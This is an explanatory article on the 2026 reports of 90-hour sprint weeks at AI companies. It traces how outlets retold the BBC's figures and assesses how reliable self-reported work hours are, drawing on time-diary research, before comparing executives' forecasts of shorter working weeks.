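# Reports of 90-hour work weeks at AI companies

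## What did the August 2026 reports say?

On 10 August 2026 the BBC published an article in which current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google described working very long hours, in some cases more than 90 in a single week. News sites in several countries repeated the story within days. Most contrasted the hours with the industry's forecasts that AI would let people work less, and with OpenAI's call earlier that year for employers to try a four-day week.

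All four companies develop AI models that rank among the most capable in the world. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes a rival assistant called Claude. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, are older and much larger businesses, and only some of their staff build AI. The term "AI lab" covers any company, or division of a company, that develops such models, so it includes all of OpenAI and Anthropic but only parts of Google and Meta.

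The highest figures in the story come from sprints, the days or weeks of intense work before a company releases a product or a model. Andersen (2026), in *AI skulle ge mer fritid* for the Swedish site Realtid, described sprints as common at technology companies but extremely long and demanding at AI companies. Long hours in the industry are also called 996, short for 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, or 72 hours. The schedule comes from China, which has outlawed it. Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed*, reported that some AI startups in California had begun to expect it of their employees.

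The account below is based on other outlets' reports of the BBC article, not the article itself. The fullest is TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). These reports all draw on the same BBC interviews, so their agreement is good evidence of what the BBC published but not further evidence that the staff were right.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The most detailed testimony about hours came from one former technical employee of OpenAI. TechSpot reported that this person worked at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving. Allwork.Space's *AI Promised A Four-Day Workweek. Tech Workers Say They’re Working 90-Hour Weeks* (2026), a story from the agency Bang Showbiz, adds that the source was anonymous and left in 2025. People also went in on weekends "just to catch up or make sure things aren't broken". The former employee described regular "crisis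 meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews, after which colleagues could suddenly lose their jobs. OpenAI did not try a four-day week while this person worked there.

The same person now works at another AI startup and puts the ordinary week there at about 50 to 60 hours, with more during sprints. These are self-reported hours, meaning hours as a person recalls or estimates them, with no log or diary behind them. The comparison between the two jobs is arguably more informative than either number alone. Someone who overestimates their hours at one employer will probably overestimate them at the next, and OpenAI still came out at least 10 hours a week heavier. (One figure was a memory and the other described a current job, which weakens the comparison somewhat.)

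The 90-hour figure came from OpenAI and Anthropic staff describing sprints, and the outlets word it slightly differently. TechSpot wrote that major development pushes at the two companies can last for weeks and involve more than 90 hours of work per week. Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*, from South Korea, states separately that sprints sometimes lasted several weeks and that some employees worked more than 90 hours in a seven-day period.

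TechSpot's wording could suggest a month in which every week exceeds 90 hours, while Asia Business Daily's allows for a month-long sprint in which only some of the team exceed 90 hours, and only in one week. The second, weaker reading is safer. It is also unclear how many people described such weeks, what jobs they held, and how many sprints a team goes through in a year.

The retellings mention Anthropic's staff only in the shared statement about sprints, and include no individual account comparable to the former OpenAI employee's. According to TechSpot, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to the BBC's requests for comment, so neither has confirmed or disputed the hours.

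### Meta

At Meta, the main complaint was that the company forced workers onto AI teams. A current employee and a former employee, both anonymous, told the BBC that workers called this being "drafted". "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit," the former employee said. The teams develop AI that can do software engineering and other jobs, and they build systems to test how close a model comes to human work. The former employee, who saw no clear endpoint to the work, said, "You're literally working in teams of people trying to replicate humans doing jobs."

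Two Meta workers also told the BBC that they worked late and at weekends, and felt on call in their time off. In TechSpot's account, neither gave a figure for their weekly hours. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment.

The draft itself has good independent support. Four months before the BBC article, Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026) described an internal memo by Maher Saba, the head of a new unit called Applied AI Engineering. Saba had at first invited volunteers, but the memo, answering an employee's question, said that Meta was moving its "strongest talent" into the unit and that "the transfers aren't optional". The unit was to build tools and evaluations for AI agents, programs that write code and carry out complex tasks on their own. Saba said the goal was for agents to do most of the work of building, testing and shipping Meta's products while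 human staff monitored them. The former employee gave the BBC a similar account.

The reassignments were also large. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) is based on another internal memo, dated 18 May, from Meta's chief people officer. The Applied AI unit alone had roughly 6,500 people, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*, an account of discontent inside the unit. The two totals probably overlap. Before the reassignments, engineers at Meta had mostly chosen their own teams, and those moved against their will were calling themselves draftees. Many of them were labelling data, which means marking up or rating examples for a model to learn from.

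The same month, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter from The Pragmatic Engineer, reported that some teams lost 30 to 40% of their people and struggled with their workloads. So the pressure probably affected engineers who stayed on their old teams as well as those who had to leave them.

Meta then let engineers opt out, though The State of AI argued that this left the original reason for the draft in place. The State of AI also reported that chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth conceded the company had done an "atrocious job" of explaining the unit's purpose to the people it had moved there. Workers told the BBC that by the time Meta softened the policy, many employees were already on AI projects.

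The earlier reporting supports what the two Meta employees said about having no choice, and a memo from the head of the unit is about the strongest evidence one could expect. The reporting gives much less support for the late nights and weekends. Neither Reuters nor The Next Web gives a figure for weekly working hours in Applied AI.

### Google

The Google testimony comes from one former engineer, Amin Shali, who left the company in May 2026. He said that after Google moved processing units and memory storage to AI projects, internal engineering systems that had relied on them began to fail more often, and engineers had to work through the night to deal with the failures. Shali also blamed big companies' heavy reliance on AI tools for "a bad culture with excess pressure on engineers". He told the BBC that his sleep and health have improved since he left. TechSpot reported that a Google spokesperson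 declined to comment.

Unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic staff, Shali described the problems AI development causes for the people around it, whose systems lose computing power to it. The retellings don't include a weekly total of hours for him. His account is somewhat more credible because he spoke on the record, where former colleagues can contradict him. But the link he drew between the moved hardware and the failing systems is one engineer's diagnosis, and Google has neither accepted nor denied it.

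### What a 90-hour week means

The table spreads each of the weekly totals over five, six and seven days. The daily figures are hours of work, without breaks.

| Week | Total hours | Over five days | Over six days | Over seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard full-time week | 40 | 8 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Former OpenAI employee's current job at a startup | 50–60 | 10–12 | 8.3–10 | 7.1–8.6 |
| The same person's usual week at OpenAI | at least 70 | 14 | 11.7 | 10 |
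| 996 | 72 | 14.4 | 12 | 10.3 |
| Sprint week at OpenAI or Anthropic | more than 90 | 18 | 15 | 12.9 |

A 90-hour week is two and a quarter times as long as a standard 40-hour week. Someone who starts at 9 a.m. and takes no breaks would finish shortly before 10 p.m. if they worked all seven days, or at midnight if they took one day off. With eight hours of sleep a night, they would have 22 hours left in the week, or a little over three a day, for meals, travel, washing and seeing other people.

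A 90-hour week is 18 hours longer than a 996 week, a difference of one and a half 996 workdays. The former OpenAI employee's usual week, outside any sprint, was 70 hours or more, roughly the same as a 996 week.

An engineer's average week over the year depends heavily on how often the sprints come. As a hypothetical example, an engineer who works 55 hours in an ordinary week and 90 hours in each of six sprint weeks a year would average 59 hours. If the ordinary week were 70 hours, the average would be about 72. Both averages are very long by most people's standards, but well below 90.

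### How the claim changed in retelling

Several headlines nevertheless presented 90 hours as the normal work week, rather than the hours worked during sprints. Allwork.Space's headline said tech workers were working 90-hour weeks, and only the body of the story mentioned sprints. TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks* limited the figure to "intense release periods" only in its text. Andersen's Swedish headline said tech staff now work 90 hours a week, though the article tied the number to sprints. TechSpot included the qualification in its subheading, which referred to 90-hour weeks "during AI sprints".

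The reports also disagree on a smaller point, whether 90 hours is a minimum or a maximum. Asia Business Daily used "up to 90 hours a week" in its headline and "more than 90 hours" in its text. TechSpot and Andersen also use "more than" when describing the sprints, so the BBC most likely did too. "Up to" understates the longest weeks, while the headlines overstate how common they are.

The Polish article *Miał być 4-dniowy tydzień pracy. Tymczasem twórcy AI ślęczą w weekendy* (Geekweek Interia, 2026) made the largest change. Its opening paragraph says that weeks of 70 to 90 hours are becoming the norm at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That range seems to combine one person's usual week at OpenAI with the sprint figure from OpenAI and Anthropic, and then to extend both to Meta. An automated question-and-answer feature below TweakTown's article also attributes "70-90 hour weeks"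 to former Meta employees, among others. The article itself calls Shali's former position an "AI-prioritized job", although he complained that AI projects had taken resources away from other systems.

The retellings also disagree on dates. Andersen dates a Google engineering director's prediction of a four-day week to 2020, whereas Asia Business Daily and Geekweek Interia date it to 2022, four years before the BBC article. Geekweek Interia also moves OpenAI's call for four-day trials back to 2025. These discrepancies don't affect the reported hours, but they are a reason to be careful with any detail that appears in only one retelling.

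Gizmodo's version contains an error in the other direction. Dellinger (2026), in *If AI Helps People Work Less, Why Are AI Lab Employees Working*, wrote that OpenAI employees reported 50 to 60 hours a week as the standard outside crunch time. TechSpot and Asia Business Daily both attribute those hours to the former employee's next job, and Asia Business Daily quotes the person as giving the figure for "the AI startup where I currently work". Dellinger almost certainly assigned the number to the wrong company, which lowered the story's only estimate of an ordinary OpenAI week by at least 10 hours. Earlier in the article, Dellinger wrote that former employees claimed to work 90-hour weeks, but did not mention sprints until the next paragraph. A reader could therefore mistake either figure for a normal week at OpenAI, though 90 hours is too high and 50 to 60 is too low.

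Two days later, InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло. Працівники ШІ-компаній працюють до 90 годин на тиждень* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Gizmodo's article, repeated the lower figure of 50 to 60 hours as the usual load at OpenAI. Its opening lines applied that figure more broadly, to employees of "OpenAI and other AI companies". They also restored the link between the 90 hours and rush periods that the BBC's sources had made.

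## How common are such weeks, and how far can reported hours be trusted?

People at AI labs had described weeks this long ten months before the BBC article. In October 2025, *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results* (Olsen and Bobrowsky, 2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week. Other evidence includes a signed account of one sprint at OpenAI, written statements about long hours from several startups, and an analysis of San Francisco companies' spending on Saturday meals. Nearly all of this evidence points towards long hours, but none of it gives the share of staff who work them.

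### Accounts from inside the labs

The Journal's range goes higher than the BBC's, and the Journal said people worked these hours "regularly", while the BBC's figure was for sprints. But the Journal's claim covers fewer people. Olsen and Bobrowsky wrote that only a fairly small subset of staff worked at this pace, many of them improving the core models or building new abilities into products. Those teams often kept working after lower-paid colleagues had gone home. For many of them, the most intense periods came during work on a model or a new product, which is close to how the BBC's sources described sprints.

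A regular 100-hour work week is hard to believe if taken literally. Someone who slept eight hours a night would have only 12 hours a week left for everything else, compared with 22 in a 90-hour week. With six hours of sleep a night, a 100-hour week would leave 26 hours, and some people could probably keep up that schedule for a month or two.

Several of the Journal's sources spoke on the record, but their accounts support the claim of intense work much better than the figure of 80 to 100 hours a week. Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that "everyone is working all the time" and that nobody was taking a holiday. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, compared the intensity to a stint in a Covid-19 testing lab. Aparna Chennapragada, a product chief at Microsoft, described a manager's "second shift" of extra work. None of the three gave a weekly total, and the reporters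 did not attribute the range to any named person.

As with the BBC story, some retellings dropped the qualification. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* opened by saying that a job at America's big AI companies now means working 80 to 100 hours a week. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) said more cautiously that overwork on this scale seemed limited to a small group of sought-after experts, some of them earning seven figures.

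The most detailed account of a single sprint comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had earlier co-founded the data company Segment. French-Owen worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, spending much of the last three months on Codex, an AI agent that writes and edits software. The team went from the first lines of code to the public launch in seven weeks, and French-Owen cut short a paternity leave to take part. *Reflections on OpenAI*, published three weeks after French-Owen left, describes working until 11 or midnight most nights, waking to a newborn at 5:30, returning to the office at 7, and working most weekends. On the night before the launch, five of the team stayed up until 4 a.m. to deploy the software, which was announced at 8 that morning.

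French-Owen gave no weekly total, but the schedule provides a rough estimate. A day from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. or midnight lasts 16 or 17 hours, or 80 to 85 hours over five days. This is the workday span, the time between a person's first and last activity of the working day, so it includes breaks. If meals, travel and family took three hours a day, 65 to 70 hours of work remain. One ten-hour weekend day would bring the week to 75 to 80 hours, and two would bring it to 85 to 90. The BBC's figure of more than 90 hours in a sprint week is therefore believable, but on this schedule it would require working both weekend days and taking very short breaks.

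French-Owen had little reason to make OpenAI look bad, and called the launch a career highlight. Pride can also exaggerate a memory, but the post thanks many teammates by name, and any of them could have objected. The post is a recollection written about two months after the launch, although Gizmodo's *An Engineer’s Diary Reveals the Human Cost of Building OpenAI’s Next Big* presented it as a diary. The difference matters for estimates of working time.

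French-Owen's account also covers very few people. About 17 people built Codex, roughly 0.6% of a company of more than 3,000. French-Owen called the sprint "probably the hardest I've worked in nearly a decade", which suggests that the other months at OpenAI were easier. Teams there varied a great deal, according to French-Owen. Some sprinted all the time, while others watched over long training runs or kept a steadier pace.

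### What employers ask for

Some startups have put the hours in writing. In August 2025, The Information reported on an email from Cognition, which makes the coding assistant Devin and was then valued at $4 billion. Cognition had bought a rival, Windsurf, three weeks earlier and had just cut 30 of Windsurf's staff. It offered the remaining 200 or so nine months' salary to leave. Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025) reported that Cognition expected those who stayed to work six-day, 80-hour weeks, or more than 13 hours a day. Entrepreneur worded the demand as at least six days *or* 80 hours a week, which might allow a six-day week of fewer than 80 hours.

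Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, then publicly defended the policy. According to dev.ua, he wrote that staff regularly worked in the office at weekends, that many of them "literally live where we work", and that the company was open about this during hiring.

The email is firm evidence of what Cognition wanted but weaker evidence of the hours its engineers worked, since a person can accept an 80-hour week and then work 65. Olsen and Bobrowsky heard from people familiar with the matter that certain startups had included an expectation of 80 hours or more in contracts. Those contracts, too, are better evidence of what the startups wanted than of the hours people worked.

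Other firms advertise their long hours, including the California startups that had begun to expect a 996 schedule. In October 2025, Axios described a startup called Sonatic that advertised on-site work "7 days a week", with free housing and a subscription to a dating service. The head of another startup told Fortune that its job description openly rules out work-life balance, but denied asking people to work a set number of hours.

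Adverts are a poor guide to how common the hours are, because a firm with a 45-hour week has no reason to announce it. A startup may also exaggerate its hours to put off applicants who would soon leave. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, wrote that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming the norm across AI startups. Orosz is a well-placed observer but gave no count to support the claim. Interview Query's *AI Was Meant to Free Workers, But Startup Employees Are Working 12-Hour*, which relays a Guardian feature, describes slightly milder conditions at San Francisco's AI startups, with routine 12-hour days (a 996 week if worked six days a week), all-nighters and weekend shifts.

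At least one prominent counterexample comes from China. *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026), published in Fortune, describes a discussion between Liang and staff at his AI lab. "We generally don't work overtime," Liang told them, according to a transcript by Tencent Technology. He argued that research needs a relaxed environment and said that DeepSeek does very few things. The lab sets no performance targets and hopes assigned work will take up no more than half of anyone's time.

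Liang is an owner describing the company's own workplace, in a country that has outlawed 996, so denying overtime carries no risk and may be prudent. The word "generally" also allows for sprints, and employees may spend the unassigned half of their time at a desk until late at night. Still, Liang was talking to employees who knew their own hours, so a plainly false claim would have been awkward. Royle quotes none of them, which leaves Liang as the only source for the claim. If it is even roughly true, one competitive lab operates without routine overtime, and no single figure can describe all AI companies.

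### Traces in spending and company data

Card payments have an advantage over testimony because they do not depend on anyone's memory. In *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025), Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate card provider Ramp, calculated what share of restaurant, takeaway and delivery payments by employees of San Francisco businesses fell in each hour of the week. The analysis compared January to August 2025 with the same months of 2024. It used shares because total card use was growing, so counts would have risen on every day of the week.

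The share of spending on Saturdays jumped between about noon and midnight, while changes on other days were small and often negative. Kharazian found no such jump in earlier years. In New York the rise was about a quarter as large and came mostly after 8 p.m., which looks more like late dinners than a full extra day of work.

Ramp's data show only that people at San Francisco companies charged more Saturday meals to company cards in 2025 than in 2024, relative to the rest of the week. Kharazian concluded from this that "996 is real", but someone who buys a sandwich at 1 p.m. could be working a 12-hour day or coming in for three hours. Some companies may have started paying for weekend meals that their staff used to buy themselves. Ramp's customer mix may also have shifted towards young startups between the two years, which would raise the Saturday share even if nobody changed their habits.

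The rise also appeared across industries. Kharazian saw this as a strength, since it means a handful of AI startups feeding their teams don't explain the pattern. But it makes the figures weaker evidence about hours at AI labs, because little of the data may concern them. Olsen and Bobrowsky cited the Ramp figures that October, as did Axios, so all three accounts of Saturday meals rest on the same data.

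Surveys would be more direct, but there seems to be no public survey of working hours at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta's AI teams. General surveys include too few of their employees to help. The US government's Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households a month, according to *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011). That is about one in 2,200 of the country's roughly 130 million households, so a company with 3,000 employees would contribute one or two people.

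Anthropic has published a statistic that comes close to logged data. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the hours worked by the company's interactive AI agents outnumbered those of its employees by 6 to 1. Calculating that ratio requires a figure for employees' hours, either logged or assumed, but the study's key findings include no weekly total per person. If the figure was an assumed 40-hour week and employees actually worked 60 hours, the true ratio would be 4 to 1.

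### Who talks to journalists, and what they remember

Without survey data, the numbers depend on people who agreed to talk to a reporter, who are not a random sample of staff. In a hypothetical lab of 3,000 people, 150 of them, or 5%, work 90-hour weeks. If those 150 are ten times as likely as their colleagues to talk to a reporter, they will make up about a third of the reporter's sources. Even if the reporter quotes every source accurately, a reader who takes them as typical will overestimate the share of staff working 90-hour weeks almost sevenfold.

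Reporters who want to establish that 90-hour weeks happen are right to look for people who have worked them. A few consistent accounts are enough to show that such weeks happen, but not how common they are. The Journal's article was about top researchers and executives from the start. The BBC's most detailed source on hours had left OpenAI, and people who leave a demanding job have probably found it harder, on average, than those who stay.

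Press reports may also miss some long weeks. People who work 13-hour days have little time for interviews. Many of the Journal's sources said they worked long hours by choice, so some of the people who work the longest weeks may have no complaint to bring to a reporter. French-Owen also describes OpenAI as very secretive. On balance, press reports probably make long weeks look more common than they are, but nobody can say by how much.

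People looking back on a job are also likely to remember the week with the 4 a.m. deployment before an uneventful one. French-Owen's post gives clock times for the seven weeks of the Codex sprint but none for an ordinary week in the rest of a 13-month stay. Similarly, if an interviewer asks "What was your longest week?", a truthful answer describes an extreme, which a headline writer may then present as typical.

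People also differ over what they count as work. Batson told the Journal that there was no longer time for social media, and that the nearest substitute was reading colleagues' theories and experiments on Anthropic's internal messaging channels, which some people would call work and others a hobby. Some companies appoint "captains" who monitor a model's outputs on short rotations, a job that may involve a lot of waiting. Someone who spends 90 hours a week at the office over six days, including two half-hour meals a day, works 84 hours if meals don't count.

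### How estimates compare with time diaries

Researchers have spent decades checking how well people estimate their own working hours, mainly by comparing the estimates with time diaries. In these surveys, people account for each part of a day in order, usually the previous day. The activities must add up to 24 hours, so a person cannot add an hour of work without taking it from sleep or another activity.

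Robinson and colleagues compared workers' estimates of their weekly hours with their diaries in the American Time Use Survey. From 2003 to 2007, more than 70,000 people went through their previous day with a telephone interviewer for the survey. Among those aged 18 to 64 with jobs, the estimates averaged over 39 hours a week and the diaries about 36. In general, people overestimated their hours by 5 to 10%.

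Robinson and colleagues found that "the greater the estimate, the greater the overestimate", and that people who claimed 60 hours or more accounted for most of the excess. Earlier studies had found the same pattern. People who reported 35 to 45 hours gave similar figures in their diaries, but the gap widened steadily among those who reported 50 to 80.

A single day is a weak basis for estimating weekly hours, so the researchers also used two Belgian surveys in which a total of 1,796 workers kept diaries for seven days in a row, recording when each activity started and ended. Their estimates were wrong in the same way, and those who claimed the longest weeks overstated their hours the most.

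The reason people overstate their work hours is less certain. Robinson and colleagues suspected that people adjust their answers towards what sounds respectable. Americans also overstated their housework and their time at religious services, and understated their sleep. If so, workers' estimates are a poor guide to hours at AI companies, where long hours carry some prestige. One startup executive joked to the Journal about a "0-0-2" schedule, midnight to midnight with a two-hour break at weekends.

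Another explanation is that people with irregular schedules and no time clock have little to base their estimates on. In the United States, the gap between estimates and diaries grew from 1.3 hours in 1965 to 6.2 in 1985, as more people moved into such jobs. But it had shrunk to 2.4 hours by 2003–07, which this explanation doesn't account for.

The main table in the 2011 study also contains a serious error, as Frazis and Stewart (2014) showed in *Is the workweek really overestimated?* Among people who reported at least 35 hours, the table put the estimates for the previous week at 43.9 hours for women, 46.7 for men and 43.5 for everyone, but the average for a whole group must lie between the averages for its women and its men. Robinson could no longer find the programs that had produced the table.

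Frazis and Stewart, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, then redid the calculation from the same surveys. The figures below show how many more hours per week the estimates gave than the diaries, for all workers.

| Question people answered | Robinson and colleagues | Frazis and Stewart |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weekly hours, asked at the diary interview | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Usual weekly hours, asked 2–5 months earlier | 3.6 | 2.0 |
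| Hours actually worked last week, asked 2–5 months earlier | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The overstatement almost vanished when people were asked about last week. When Frazis and Stewart used only diaries from the part of the month that the question covers, people *under*stated their hours by 0.9 a week. The wording probably helps, because interviewers ask first whether the person took any time off last week, then whether they worked any extra hours, and only then for the total. Frazis and Stewart suggest that people asked for their "usual" hours may give the hours they work in their most common week, which is longer than their average week once time off is counted.

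This makes some of the claims about AI labs more trustworthy than others. An engineer who goes through last week day by day with a reporter could well give an accurate total. The former OpenAI employee's figure of at least 70 hours in most weeks is a "usual hours" answer about a job that ended no later than the previous year. It is unclear how the people who described 90-hour sprints arrived at their number.

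After the recalculation, overstatement still rose with reported hours. But Frazis and Stewart objected to the conclusion that people who work long hours exaggerate more. Jacobs (1998) had already challenged that conclusion in *Measuring Time at Work*. Robinson and colleagues summarise the argument as regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme readings to contain more error than ordinary ones.

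Suppose everyone in a group works 80 hours a week, and a third of them report 70, a third 80 and a third 90. The group's average is correct, but everyone who reported 90 overstated their hours by ten. In Frazis and Stewart's notation, a reported figure is the true figure plus an error, *h* = *h*\* + *e*. Selecting the highest values of *h* therefore tends to select high values of *e* too.

News stories about 90-hour weeks feature the highest reported hours. The BBC's figure was the top of the range its sources described, so it is more likely than the lower figures to be too high. This would be true even if people at AI labs estimated their hours as accurately as other people do.

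The size of that error is hard to estimate. At the average overstatement of 5 to 10%, a claimed 90 hours would mean 82 to 86 hours of work, but the error is probably larger than average for a claim this high. If it were 25%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the true total would be 72 hours, the same as a 996 week. The diary studies are little help at this level because the American data grouped together all claims of 75 hours or more, and the Belgian surveys had too few women claiming 70 hours or more to report a result for them.

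Diaries have weaknesses too. Their totals include whatever a person calls work, including gossip and personal browsing, so true working time may be lower than even the diaries suggest. But the American survey may also have missed some people with very long weeks, because only about 56% of those approached took part, and someone working 90 hours a week was probably harder than most to reach by telephone.

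A claimed 90-hour week is still unusually long after correcting for overstatement. Robinson and colleagues note that people who claim longer weeks also record longer working hours in their diaries than people who claim shorter ones.

### From peak weeks to a yearly average

Suppose an engineer takes four weeks of holiday and works 90 hours in each of 12 sprint weeks and 60 hours in each of the other 36. That adds up to 12 × 90 + 36 × 60 = 3,240 hours, or an average of 67.5 hours per working week. The table varies these assumptions, and all of its figures are hypothetical.

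| Sprint weeks at 90 hours | Ordinary weeks | Hours in an ordinary week | Average week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (one sprint as long as Codex) | 41 | 60 | 64.4 |
| 12 | 36 | 50 | 60.0 |
| 12 | 36 | 60 | 67.5 |
| 12 | 36 | 70 | 75.0 |

The average depends more on the length of an ordinary week than on the number of sprint weeks. Increasing the sprint weeks from seven to 12 adds about three hours to the average, while lengthening the ordinary week from 50 hours to 70 adds 15. Yet the reporting on AI labs concentrates on the sprints.

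If people overstate their hours, the true averages are even lower. If the engineer's figures for both kinds of week were 10% too high, the 67.5-hour average would fall to about 61 hours, which is still about 50% longer than a standard 40-hour week.

### What data would settle the question

A reliable answer would need a random sample of staff from every kind of team, not only those that train models. The sample would not have to be large. If 5% of a lab's employees worked 90-hour weeks, a sample of 200 would measure that share with a margin of error of about three percentage points, enough to tell a small group of overworked specialists from a company-wide norm.

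The survey would also have to run several times a year, since a single round could fall during a sprint or miss every one. It would need fixed rules for counting meals, time on call and evenings spent reading work messages.

Better ways to record hours already exist. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (2002) argued that surveys should help people with irregular schedules recall their hours more systematically, and proposed a weekly work grid. In a French survey that used such a grid, workers recorded exactly when they started and stopped each day. Robinson and colleagues report that the results were much closer to diary figures than ordinary estimates were, although the people who gave the highest estimates were again the furthest from the diary figures.

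Robinson and colleagues also proposed a study design that would suit AI labs well. Workers would predict their hours for the coming week, keep a diary for seven days, and then estimate from memory how long they had worked. Running the study during a sprint and again in a quiet month would show both how long each week really was and how much people at these companies overstate it.

The labs could answer part of the question with data they probably already have, such as door-badge and login records. These would show the span of each workday, how many people are active at midnight or on a Sunday, and in how many weeks of the year. They would not show breaks or work done away from the keyboard, so a survey would still be needed to measure hours worked. It would work best if managers could not see individual answers, because where performance reviews are as harsh as the former OpenAI employee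 described, people have a good reason to report long hours even if they don't work them.

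## What have AI executives promised about shorter working weeks?

OpenAI's call for employers to try a four-day week, mentioned in many reports of the BBC article, was a policy proposal with several conditions. Other technology executives have made vaguer forecasts, most without a date. A few expect or want people to stay just as busy.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's 13-page paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published on 6 April 2026, covers how governments might prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. In the passage that NDTV quoted, OpenAI asks for incentives for companies and trade unions to run temporary pilots of a four-day, 32-hour week on full pay that "hold output and service levels constant". The hours saved would then become a permanently shorter week, paid leave that staff can save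 up, or both.

The most important condition is that output must not fall. A team that goes from 40 hours to 32 without producing less must produce 25% more per hour (40 ÷ 32 = 1.25). If AI makes people 25% more productive, an employer can cut the week to 32 hours with the same output, keep the 40-hour week and get 25% more output, or split the gain, for example with a 36-hour week and 12.5% more output. OpenAI's pilots would use the whole gain to shorten the week. Executives disagree more about this choice than about whether AI makes people faster.

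Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits* quotes another condition from the paper, that workers' benefits should improve "when routine workload declines and operating costs fall". A company whose workload and costs are both rising could reasonably say this doesn't yet apply to it.

The company's own summary, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists "efficiency dividends" for workers as one of 20 ideas and describes them as better benefits, higher pay or reduced hours, so an employer could follow that advice without shortening anyone's hours. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI also proposes in the paper that companies put more money into pensions, healthcare and childcare if AI cuts their costs, and opposes using AI to increase people's workloads.

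*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's web page introducing the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The Next Web (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told Axios the paper was a starting point and not a prescription. OpenAI recommended trials of a four-day week but did not promise one.

### Forecasts of a three- or four-day week

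The Google forecast mentioned in several BBC retellings comes from a company blog post of 7 December 2022 (not 2020, the date in the Swedish retelling). In the heading, Kamelia Aryafar, then a senior engineering director at Google Cloud, predicted that AI would be "the primary driver for moving to a 4-day work week". In the more cautious text under that heading, Aryafar (2022, *IT prediction*) wrote that by 2025 AI would allow developers to complete a week's work in four days or less.

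That forecast is about capacity. It implies the same 25% gain as OpenAI's pilots, but includes no claim that employers would give anyone the fifth day off. The post ends with a question about how readers will spend their "newfound free time", yet several of its examples are about extra output, such as software that helps call-centre teams manage up to 28% more conversations at once. A gain of that size in output per hour would be enough for a four-day week, but Google presented it as more conversations, not fewer hours. The post was also advertising, since every example in it is a Google Cloud product.

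Eric Yuan, the chief executive of the video-call company Zoom, went further in a September 2025 interview with the New York Times, predicting that "every company will support three days, four days a week" (Burleigh, 2025, *Zoom’s CEO agrees with Bill Gates, Jensen Huang, and Jamie Dimon*). People who went from five eight-hour days to three would have to produce two-thirds more per hour to keep output constant. Yuan made a similar forecast the following month, according to Tech.co's *Yet Another CEO Predicts a Shorter Workweek Thanks to AI* (2025).

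The table lists these forecasts with others that Burleigh and ITPro collected.

| Year | Who | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Kamelia Aryafar, Google Cloud | A week's work in four days or less | By 2025 |
| 2023 | Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase | Three and a half days | When today's children are working |
| 2023 | Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | Three days | "Eventually" |
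| 2025 | Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | "Probably" four days | No date |
| 2025 | Eric Yuan, Zoom | Three or four days | No date |

Only Aryafar's forecast has a deadline. Innovation & Tech Today's *Is the Four-Day Workweek the Future?* describes an earlier prediction by Yuan that also had one, which was that AI would enable a four-day week by 2025. By September of that year, the four-day week was still far from normal, and Yuan was forecasting a week that might be even shorter, without giving a date.

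None of the quoted forecasts mentions pay, which is a large omission because many people would not welcome a three-day week on three days' pay. The forecasts are also in days rather than hours, and four ten-hour days add up to the same 40 hours as five eight-hour days. Burleigh points out that the same work may be squeezed into fewer days, and Huang expects people to be "busier in the future than now".

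Yuan conceded that AI will eliminate some roles, such as some entry-level engineering work, while creating others, such as managing AI agents. Dimon also expected it to replace some jobs. If a company cuts a fifth of its staff and the rest go on working 40 hours, its total hours fall by as much as if it had kept everyone and moved them to 32, but the remaining employees don't get a shorter week.

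History also gives reason to doubt these forecasts. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology would bring a 15-hour week, as a researcher who has studied the four-day week for seven years noted in Fortune (2026). Americans averaged 38 hours in 1950 and average 34 now. At that rate, the average would take almost another 40 years to reach 32. AI may well be a bigger change than the computer or the internet, but the forecasts don't explain why employers would treat the gains from AI differently from earlier ones.

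### Executives who expect people to stay busy

In July 2026, about three months after OpenAI's paper came out, Altman sounded much less hopeful about free time than the paper did. He said on the podcast *Relentless* that technology had long promised people more leisure and, in Hola's longer quotation, that "it has gone in that direction". But he added that "we never get the promise of the four-hour workweek at mass scale", and he did not expect AI to change that.

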